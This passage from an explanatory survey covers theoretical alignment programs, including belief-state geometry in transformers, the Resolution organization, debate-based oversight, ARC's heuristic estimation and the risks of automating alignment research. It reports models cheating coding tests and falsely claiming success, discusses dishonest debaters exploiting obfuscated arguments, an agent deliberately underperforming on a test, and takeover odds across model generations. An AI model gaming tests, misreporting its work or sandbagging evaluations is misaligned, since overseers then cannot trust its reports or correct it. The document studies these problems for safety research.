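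Wentworth's case for the program depends only partly on how people build AI. In a 2021 reply to Shah, he named three uses for it: understanding humans as agents, choosing the properties of agents that people build on purpose, and anticipating the properties of agents that training produces by accident. He expected understanding humans to matter most, followed by anticipating accidental agents, though he added that the order depends partly on the path to AGI. Evolution has already selected humans, so a theorem about the form of human values would remain useful under any AI paradigm. But the theorem's assumptions would have to be true of humans, and Wentworth says that the assumptions of the coherence theorems are not.

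## Computational mechanics: belief states predicted and found in transformers

The world-model theorems imply that a capable agent has certain information about its environment, but they don't specify how a network represents it. Simplex, a research organization founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, predicts the representation using computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with the limits of prediction. Before a network is trained, Simplex calculates what geometric pattern its activations should form.

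### What a predictor has to keep track of

A hidden Markov process has a state that nobody can observe. At each step it emits a visible token and may move to another state. Even someone who knows the rules of the process has to infer its current state from the tokens. Their belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. If two histories lead to the same belief state, every possible future is equally likely after either one, so distinguishing between them doesn't improve prediction.

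Suppose there are two states, A and B. State A emits 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and for B these are reversed. After each token, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.75 and switches with probability 0.25. A predictor that starts out undecided sees a 0:

1. Multiply each state's probability by its chance of emitting 0. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B.
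2. Rescale so that the two add up to one, which gives 0.8 and 0.2.
3. Allow for a switch. The probability of A is now 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and that of B is 0.35.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the belief state as a row of probabilities. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting token x while moving from one particular state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the numbers in the row, so the denominator does the rescaling.

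A second 0 would raise the probability of A to 0.691, and a 1 would lower it to 0.409. Every history corresponds to a point on the line from 0 to 1, but many points on the line are unreachable. After a 0, the probability of A is always between 0.565 and 0.702, and after a 1 it is between 0.298 and 0.435. The upper range also has a gap, from 0.628 to 0.669, which separates histories that end in 10 from those that end in 00. Looking further back reveals smaller and smaller gaps, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a figure with similar structure at every scale. With three hidden states, belief states are points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional figure called a simplex.

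Training usually scores a language model only on the next token, but predicting well may require the model to keep information that only helps with later tokens. Suppose a process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that forgets it before seeing the second will have to guess the third.

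A recurrent network carries its memory from one step to the next, so if it predicts as well as possible, that memory must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A transformer can look back at the whole text at every step, so Shai and colleagues found the implication for transformers much less obvious and treated it as a hypothesis to test.

### The fractal inside a transformer

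Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The state stays the same 90 percent of the time, and 85 percent of tokens match the current state. The belief states form a fractal in a triangle.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on ten-token sequences. Its residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, had 64 activations at each position. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief state b and recorded the final activations a. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c closest to b across all inputs.

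The fractal appeared in the activations, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. A map fitted on 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the remaining 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the center of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the fractal from arbitrary data. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

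Mess3 is a weak test in one respect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mess3's belief states can be calculated linearly from the next-token probabilities. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction.

The process with two random bits and a third that compares them is more informative because many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found the geometry of these belief states in the combined activations of all the layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between points in the network's representation closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

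### Attention, recurrence and separate parts

Bayesian updating is sequential, whereas a transformer's attention layer handles all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer updates beliefs in parallel on Mess3. Attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, and the correction is smaller for more distant tokens.

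In the two-state example, the latest 0 would add 0.15 to the probability of A, and a 0 one step earlier would add only 0.075, because the state may have switched since then. After two zeros the sum is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.725, while the correct value is 0.691. Piotrowski and colleagues calculated the distorted fractal that such sums produce for Mess3 and found a close match in the activations just after attention. The rest of the layer then brought this fractal close to the correct one. The intermediate steps therefore depend on the architecture, even though the final geometry follows from the data.

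Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, compared transformers with three types of recurrent network. All four learned essentially the same geometry, which untrained networks did not show. No finite set of hidden states can generate two of the processes they studied. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, could generate one of them, but no finite quantum system could generate the other. Yet for both, three numbers are enough to summarize what any history implies about the future. Trained transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) reproduced the angles between these summaries with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. The networks did no quantum computation, but the result shows that a distribution over hidden states is only one case of the more general summary that networks learn.

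For realistic data, and even for a board game, the full belief state would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested a possible solution by combining five independent processes into one stream of tokens. Each process has a belief state of three numbers, which rescaling reduces to two dimensions. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

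In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations. Even when noise linked the processes, so that tracking them separately lost information, transformers first learned to track them separately and added dimensions later. Recurrent networks only partly shared this inductive bias toward breaking the world into parts. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda relies on a similar simplification for worlds that contain many objects, but these results don't settle how close to independent the parts of real text are.

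### Tests on language models

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) extends the theory to training data from several sources. A predictor then has to infer both the source and its hidden state. If it has learned about many biased coins and now sees tosses of a fair one, its predictions should get worse at first, because a few chance heads suggest a biased coin. Simplex reports that small networks behave this way. On this account, a language model learns from its prompt because it is narrowing down the source.

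Balcells and colleagues tested whether this produces belief states in six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which the team had newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

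The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models could predict well, and probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences with only short-range patterns. For most processes, the real sequences still gave better results, and the advantage was larger where the theory implied it should be. In four representative cases, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. On several processes, the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better than a rule that uses only the last letter.

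The evidence from more natural text is much weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while a program pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed every 20 tokens or so, always to one of its two neighbors on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained on this text, represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped without following the ring, still scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit came from recognizing the directions, and only about 0.08 could come from learning the order in which they follow one another.

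In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for naturally occurring simplex-shaped representations in Gemma-2-9B. Of 13 candidate groups of features, five passed a test of whether the features in combination predicted the next token better than any one of them alone. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Only one of the five also had support when Levinson changed the activations and observed the resulting text. That group seemed to track grammatical person ("I", "you", "they"), although the "you" corner was hard to identify. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is difficult to confirm because nobody knows the true hidden states of English.

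### Does the network use the belief state?

A successful linear probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by replacing the represented belief with another and checking whether the predictions change to match.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did this with a transformer trained on the behavior of two simulated agents that react to each other. Probes recovered the belief state for each agent from a separate part of the activations, with an R² of at least 0.992. The team then replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different history would have produced. The edit scored about 98 percent on a scale where 0 means it had no effect and 100 means the new predictions were as accurate as the network's normal ones. So the transformer was using these representations, although the method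 didn't work for every process they tried.

Balcells and colleagues found that editing the belief state in the last third of language models' layers moved predictions toward those implied by the new belief. Random beliefs had no such effect. However, next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so an edit normally changes both, and the part of the edit that changes next-token probabilities might cause the whole effect. The team also made edits that changed the belief but not the next-token probabilities. They could follow these changes through later layers, but did not establish whether the changes affect predictions of later tokens.

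### A calculation that does not mention transformers

A researcher can calculate the belief states of a process knowing only its rules and that the task is prediction. The calculation involves no layers, attention, parameters or gradient descent, but the researcher can then check the result on a transformer. Computational mechanics is therefore important to the question of hedging, because it shows that a theory can be independent of the present paradigm and still make testable predictions about the inside of today's networks.

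Only the mathematical part of this work is known to apply beyond deep learning. An optimal predictor needs nothing from the past beyond what the belief state contains, and this would hold for any future predictor. The finding that networks represent the belief state in a form that a linear map can read is empirical. This linear form seems to result from training, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the random-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. All the systems tested so far are neural networks trained by gradient descent, including recurrent networks, which have a different architecture but belong to the same paradigm.

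The theory also describes ideal prediction of data that resemble the training data. Simplex expects a network's behavior on such data to depend mainly on the data, but its behavior in unfamiliar situations to depend on the architecture as well. Alignment researchers most need to know what a system will do in unfamiliar situations, so the part of the theory that transfers most easily to a new paradigm leaves out much of what matters for safety.

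### Beliefs without goals

A belief state also contains no information about a system's goals. A farmer and a hiker may agree that the chance of rain is 70 percent, while the farmer hopes for rain and the hiker hopes for sun. Reading this probability from their brains would not reveal what either of them wanted. Shai and colleagues left reward-trained agents, whose goals are a more direct concern, to future research.

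If the people who wrote the training text count as different sources in Simplex's sense, a prompt changes a language model's belief about what kind of person is writing. A probe for that belief might show when a model starts to write as a deceptive character. To build one, researchers would have to find the relevant hidden states in ordinary text, where Levinson's search found only one candidate that passed both tests.

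## Resolution: deep learning theory and agent foundations in one organization

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) founded Sequent, a nonprofit, to pursue several theoretical approaches to alignment at once. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, leads the research. Murfet is another founder. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that Sequent wanted 40 to 80 full-time employees within a couple of years and $100–150 million to start.

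The founders then discovered that a friend had launched a startup also called Sequent a month before them. They renamed theirs Resolution two weeks after its launch. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the change of coordinates that makes it possible to calculate Watanabe's learning coefficient.

At AISI, the Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program that funds alignment research. Irving (2025) argued that the field needed more independent ideas and expertise. At Resolution, he still wants to hire mathematicians and physicists, but he is betting more heavily on AI systems that do research.

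Resolution soon announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Dewey worked when he assessed MIRI's research in 2017. The base is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the sole funder for now. By early August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had absorbed Timaeus and had almost 30 staff. It has also taken in an agent foundations team of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni.

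### Several bets, all of which could fail

In its launch announcement, Resolution described AI companies' alignment methods as "essentially reactive". The companies find bad behavior and train it away, but have no principled way of knowing when this will stop working. Resolution wants reasons to believe that good behavior in training and testing will carry over to situations nobody can control, such as long tasks in the outside world. Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to provide such reasons, so they chose to pursue several, any of which could fail.

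In a June 29, 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving listed six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI whose work people can't check unaided), complexity theory, the personas that language models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. A handful of research directors will report to Irving and have wide freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire.

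The founders also expect each area to address the others' limitations. They say singular learning theory might identify the "knobs", meaning when and how to intervene in training, but can't determine the right settings. Patterning has this limitation, since someone has to specify the desired change before the method can calculate the data. Scalable oversight might supply that specification by helping people judge which behavior they want.

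### A guarantee with assumptions about training

One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that honesty is the winning strategy even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

Resolution would like to prove asymptotic guarantees for methods of this kind. Such a guarantee states that the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. In symbols, for every tolerance ε there is an amount of training N beyond which

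P(unsafe behavior) ≤ ε.

Theorists have proved guarantees like this for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution explicitly does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It plans to assume that training has certain properties and derive the guarantee from those assumptions. Its experimenters would then try to make real training satisfy the assumptions as closely as possible, even if it never satisfies them exactly.

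A natural assumption about debate is that training reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own. A proof that every equilibrium is safe would be useless if training never reached one in practice. Resolution therefore wants to use learning theory and game theory to determine which equilibria training can reach. This is a more modest goal for learning theory than explaining why neural networks generalize, but it still requires an account of what gradient descent does.

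The safety of the equilibria is also in doubt. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater might suspect a mistake, but the other could demand to know where it was. Irving says there is still no good solution to these "obfuscated arguments", and that any form of scalable oversight may run into them.

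Even a correct theorem would leave two gaps. It would not specify the size of N, which might exceed the amount of training any developer could afford. It would also prove nothing about a network that only nearly satisfies its assumptions, unless someone separately proved that small violations barely weaken its conclusion.

### Predicting a network's behavior without running it

Resolution also hopes to exchange ideas with researchers on heuristic arguments, which estimate how a network behaves by analyzing its weights instead of running it on many inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano returned to lead in 2026, developed this approach. For example, if a ReLU neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one can calculate that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without trying any inputs. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic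 estimation for wide random MLPs* extended such calculations to whole networks with random weights by tracking an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. For layers of n neurons and an error of about ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes at most on the order of n/ε². With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although the unoptimized program was often slower in practice. Its advantage was larger for events too rare for sampling to catch, which matters because a dangerous model might misbehave only in circumstances that never arise in testing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that such methods can match any estimation procedure if they also have the history of the network's training.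 One could then estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. But the existing method needs random weights, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. If the project is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

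### Theory as a filter for automated research

Resolution's founders think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may arrive within a few years, too soon for theory to mature at its usual pace. They hope AI will do much of the research. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run experiments. AI models have also started to produce new mathematics, such as a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

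If machines produce research faster than people can judge it, people will have trouble telling real progress from apparent progress. According to the launch announcement, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for this purpose. Irving argues that AI does best at tasks whose answers can be checked, and that checking a proof is easier than judging what an experiment implies about alignment. Experiments can still provide a different kind of test for a result that has been proved.

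Soares and Fallenstein thought theory was necessary because testing could not replace understanding. Irving adds a new argument for mathematical alignment research, which is that theory may now also be the easier kind of work to automate. This argument becomes stronger as AI improves within the present paradigm.

But checking a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Someone still has to decide whether "unsafe behavior" in the theorem matches what people fear in practice. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models lack the judgment of the best researchers. Its theories will be simplified "toy" models, so experiments would still be needed even after a formal proof. Much of the planned mathematics is also informal, and an informal proof can be persuasive but wrong.

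Irving hopes people will concentrate on definitions while machines prove theorems, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests. He also hopes the missing ideas are fairly shallow, since hardly anyone has looked for them. A good definition might then lead to progress in six months or a year, whereas a theory that needed decades of deep mathematics would come too late.

### Errors that nobody notices

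Two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not secretly sabotaging it.

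The problem is tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence is hostile by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. If they train AI on their flawed judgments, it will learn to produce research that looks right to them, and the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

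Individually sound results can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false and undermines every paper, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10 percent. AI researchers that share weights and training data are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

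Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to spot. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake a human is unlikely to make. Later arguments may use concepts that no human can follow. Some models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

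In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. The same is true when developers try to make AI more capable, because a mistake produces a weak model, which they notice and fix. Irving contrasts this kind of failure with a takeover by supposing that each new superhuman model has a 20 percent chance of being disappointingly weak and a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. Developers can recover from the first failure but not the second. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through five generations without a takeover would be 33 percent.

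*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence in favor of automation. It reports progress on ten specific failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The paper cautions that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. It therefore supports automating the part of alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about least.

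Theory helps with only some of their objections. A formally verified proof removes one kind of error, and a better theory of generalization might show when skill at checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest learning theory as one way to study this. But deciding whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real system has no clear standard of success, so a portfolio of theorems would still depend on the judgment that is hardest to automate.

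### What the agent foundations team joined for

The agent foundations team has a different view of what is missing. Gillen wrote that "fundamental changes in how we understand minds" must come before anyone can build a superintelligence that enhances human agency and doesn't kill everyone. He hopes agent foundations will let AI developers reason precisely about situations they have never seen, as engineers in most other fields can. His view resembles the version of the discontinuity bet in which controllable AI needs something new, but he calls for new understanding, not necessarily a new way of building AI.

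The team is currently working on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen also wants to preserve curiosity as a motive, because without it researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. This is hard to reconcile with Irving's hope that the missing definitions are shallow.

Gillen considers this work, like most AI safety research, unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race toward it. Irving thinks the most likely scenario is full superintelligence in two or three years. If both are right, Resolution is funding a team whose work will probably come too late, unless automation speeds it up enormously. The team joined partly to try speeding up its work this way, but Gillen doesn't know how much AI will help. He also worried that research on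 automation might make AI more capable in general, though his best guess is that Resolution will avoid such research. He said that by joining he was not endorsing everything else the organization does, morally or technically.

### What the portfolio hedges

Resolution shows that an organization can make several bets without asking any researcher to compromise between them. Murfet's colleagues can keep studying how networks learn while Gillen's team studies minds in general. But the founders are hedging mainly because they don't know which alignment method will work, and only incidentally against a change of paradigm. Irving has thought since about 2018 that language models combined with reinforcement learning could lead all the way to superintelligence. He values agent foundations partly for its ways of thinking about models that reason about themselves, and Resolution expects to apply some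 of its ideas to existing language models.

A portfolio also protects less if its parts fail together. Suppose each of the six areas has a 10 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47 percent. Now suppose they all depend on automated research, which has a 20 percent chance of working, and that if it works, each area independently has a 50 percent chance of success. Each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to just under 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but Resolution's bets do all rely on automation and face the same deadline. Some also depend on each other, since a proof about debate is of little use without a way to train debaters that satisfy its assumptions.

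Irving gave Reed several reasons why short timelines shouldn't lead Resolution to put everything into its most promising area. Extra spending on one area brings diminishing returns, and people may still disagree about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligence. He also wants researchers to know that Resolution won't suddenly dismiss them or cut off their resources. That assurance matters to a team that includes two people MIRI let go in 2024, but it depends on the leadership and, for now, on a single funder.

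Kosoy's group, CORAL, remains separate, although Gillen includes infra-Bayesianism in the tradition his team wants to build on. In an undated funding proposal for CORAL that was online by March 2026, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 "in the past year". The money came from the British research agency ARIA, MIRI, two funds that support AI safety work and a donor lottery, and some of it went directly to Kosoy. Resolution's base grant would cover 270 years of spending at that rate, though it has to pay for dozens of people and a lot of computing. CORAL's team consisted of Kosoy and Appel. The proposal asked for enough to employ a third researcher for about a year, but it raised nothing.

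## What each program is worth if the paradigm changes and if it does not

Anyone who funds or joins one of these programs has to guess how much of the work would still be useful if the paradigm changed, and how useful it would be if the paradigm stayed the same. The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each program. Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability have separate rows because the first is a body of theorems and the second relies on measurements and retraining experiments.

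| Program | What the theorems are about | Premises that involve neural networks | What researchers have checked on real networks | What survives a change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Bayesian learning with continuous parameters | None by name, but ReLU networks aren't analytic and gradient descent isn't Bayesian updating | LLC estimates match exact values in deep linear networks | The theorems, for models with continuous parameters; the estimator, if there are also gradients |
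| Developmental interpretability | How the posterior near a trained solution responds to data | Gradient descent must respond to new data roughly as the posterior does | Chosen data changed which algorithm small transformers learned, and weakened a style bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model | The susceptibility formula, if there are parameters; few findings about heads or stages |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Learning agents, environments and sequence predictors | None | Nothing | All the theorems |
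| Infra-Bayesianism | Guarantees for agents with incomplete models | None, but the upper bounds cover only particular algorithms | Nothing; the first working agents contain no networks | All the theorems |
| Selection theorems | What an agent must know in order to perform well | None, but the agent must do well on many goals | Nothing on large networks | The theorems, for any system that is competent enough |
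| Computational mechanics | The data and the best possible predictor of them | None in the calculation; the linear form of the representation is an observation about networks | The predicted geometry appeared in small networks and, for artificial sequences, in language models | The calculation, but perhaps not the probes |

A theorem that doesn't depend on any actual system will still be true if engineers change their methods, but it may become irrelevant. The learning-theoretic agenda, infra-Bayesianism and the selection theorems have results of this kind, and nobody has yet shown that we can learn anything new from them about the large networks that exist now. How the other programs would fare depends on the kind of change.

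### A new neural architecture

If another architecture replaces the transformer but developers still train it by gradient descent, the paradigm, strictly speaking, stays the same. Many critics of large language models, though, have a change of this size in mind.

If another kind of network replaced transformers, Watanabe's theorems and the LLC estimator would work as well as they do now, but findings about attention, such as which heads perform induction, would not apply to the new network. Researchers would have to identify its components, measure the susceptibilities again and find out which components work together.

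How much else carries over depends on whether networks of different designs learn similar things from the same data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that they often do. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, perform about as well as transformers when both get the same computation, data and training recipe. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far this convergence extends, and that it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

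In computational mechanics, transformers and recurrent networks learned the same belief-state geometry, but in patterning, the data weights that Wang and colleagues calculated on one company's transformer were of little use on another company's. A plausible explanation is that the data largely determine what a good network represents, while the right correction for a bias depends on how a particular network learned it. If so, a new architecture would disrupt computational mechanics very little, because that program's predictions come from the data. It would disrupt patterning more, because researchers would have to repeat measurements that took thousands of hours on expensive chips.

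### A learner without trained parameters

A more drastic change would be a learner with no adjustable parameters. Kosoy's sequence predictor, which predicts the next symbol by a vote over earlier occurrences, is a simple example. It has no weights to perturb, so researchers could not use the LLC, susceptibilities or patterning on it.

Part of SLT's mathematics would survive in a simpler form. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers a list of separate hypotheses instead of a continuous space, and gives each one a prior probability of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its description in bits. The free energy of a single hypothesis is then exactly

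F_n = nL_n + K log 2.

A 100-bit hypothesis without parameters has a complexity penalty of about 69 nats, however large n becomes. In Watanabe's formula, the penalty λ log n grows with n because the learner has to specify its parameters more precisely as data accumulate. A hypothesis without parameters needs no such precision, so its learning coefficient λ is zero. The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity remains, but the singularities that distinguish SLT from older theories are gone. The remaining theory resembles the learning-theoretic agenda, which already measures hypotheses by the length of their descriptions.

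The calculation from computational mechanics would still apply, but Kosoy's predictor stores a list of positions in the sequence instead of a vector of activations, so researchers could not use a linear probe on it. They could only check from its outputs whether it makes the same predictions after two histories with the same belief state.

The selection theorems provide the tool most likely to remain useful if the paradigm changes. Researchers could use Richens and colleagues' bets to recover the world model of any competent agent that accepts goals posed as bets, whatever its internal structure.

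If the paradigm changes, the theorems of the learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism would still hold, and both programs would become much more useful if people built the new learner according to them. Otherwise, their upper bounds would still describe algorithms that nobody uses.

### A capability jump driven by automated research

If AI systems took over most AI research and deep learning improved abruptly, the new networks would still have parameters, losses and gradients, so SLT would apply to them no better or worse than it does today. The experimental results are less secure, because a regularity found in transformers with a few million parameters may not hold in the new networks, and the measurement tools may fail too. Ji and colleagues found that the usual LLC sampler, with standard settings, already leaves the neighborhood of a trained model with a billion parameters.

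AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists several questions that researchers would have to answer for these tools to be useful in such a situation. One is whether the LLC, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. Another is whether people can monitor such quantities efficiently enough to intervene in a large training run. The list also includes Kosoy's search for a simplicity prior that a real computer could use, because AISI wants proofs about agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI developers. All of these problems remain open, so the list shows only that AISI is interested in them.

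A jump in capability would make the selection theorems more useful, because they assume an agent that performs well on many long goals, and more capable agents come closer to that. If an agent kept the same relative success rate on goals 100 times as long, Richens and colleagues' bound on the error would fall to about a tenth of its size. But a much more capable agent might recognize the bets as a test and choose badly on purpose.

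Automation could also make human work on theory pointless if AI comes to understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from human experts working with AI, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand unless they trust AI to police itself. The oversight argument is the strongest because it would hold even if AI were better at theory than people. But it supports only theories that help an overseer judge a particular system, and a theory of average behavior across networks may not do that.

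An AI that can transform deep learning might also discover its replacement, so a capability jump may be brief, with a change of paradigm soon afterward. Steven Byrnes (2025), who expects a new paradigm, considers this possibility in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks language models will help researchers the way search engines and programming libraries do, without making the discovery themselves. Even if he is wrong, he sees the world before the change as the lesser problem, and one that most alignment researchers are already working on.

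### Can deep learning have a useful theory?

A specialist in deep learning needs the paradigm to last and needs it to have a theory worth finding. In 2026, researchers argued about whether deep learning has such a theory.

The older theory had failed badly on deep learning. It put an upper bound on the gap between a learner's error on training data and its error on new data by measuring how rich a set of functions the learner could fit. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could memorize images with random labels. The set of functions these networks can learn is therefore too rich for such a bound to explain why they do well on new data when the training labels are correct. One theorist, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, strongly suspected that no full theory of deep learning exists. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep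 Learning Theory'* is just as critical of the classical approach, but recommends building a replacement on singular learning theory (SLT).

Simon and 13 colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is now emerging. They call it learning mechanics and compare it to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following every molecule. Their theory would predict overall features of training, such as how the loss falls, and would be accurate in typical cases rather than give guarantees for the worst case. They are optimistic partly because researchers know the architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly and can record every weight at every step, although it is hard to understand how these interact.

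Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a standard setup, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so developers can't reuse a small network's value for a large one. Theorists studied networks as the width N goes to infinity. If they scale a layer's output by 1/√N, the parameters move so little during training that the network never learns new features. If they scale it by 1/N instead, the network does learn features, as real networks do. Greg Yang extended this analysis to deep networks and derived scaling rules under which the best learning rate hardly depends on width. Developers can then tune the learning rate on a small network, which takes less compute, and use the same value for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

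A skeptical AI safety researcher reviewed the paper and thought it made a better case that *some* theory would exist than that the theory would be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, the field had mostly explained facts people already knew, and engineers could have found Yang's rules by experiment or with a toy model. Learning mechanics also doesn't try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one.

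A few days later the reviewer partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Yang's rules drew on earlier work about how signals travel through random networks, and were not just one brilliant person's achievement, as the reviewer had thought. So the field had at least one tradition that had made cumulative progress and predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer still thought a theory of why networks generalize and which features they learn was far from established. Yang's rules probably have little to do with safety.

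In the same discussion, a defender of SLT expected posterior probabilities to govern the paths of gradient descent to a significant degree. A critic doubted that the theory works even for Bayesian learning in very large networks. The critic guessed that these networks usually start to generalize while the terms that the free energy formula omits are still larger than the ones it keeps.

Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well. The simpler one has a learning coefficient that is lower by 5, but the omitted terms favor the other by 10,000, which isn't absurd for a network with many millions of parameters. The simpler solution then wins only when 5 log n exceeds 10,000, and no dataset will ever be that large. But if the learning coefficients differ by 1,000, about 22,000 examples are enough. The defender wanted to find out by experiment where the approximation works, and the critic thought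 theorists could also estimate the omitted terms directly. Both suggestions are sensible, and knowing where the approximation works would help determine how much SLT is worth if deep learning continues.

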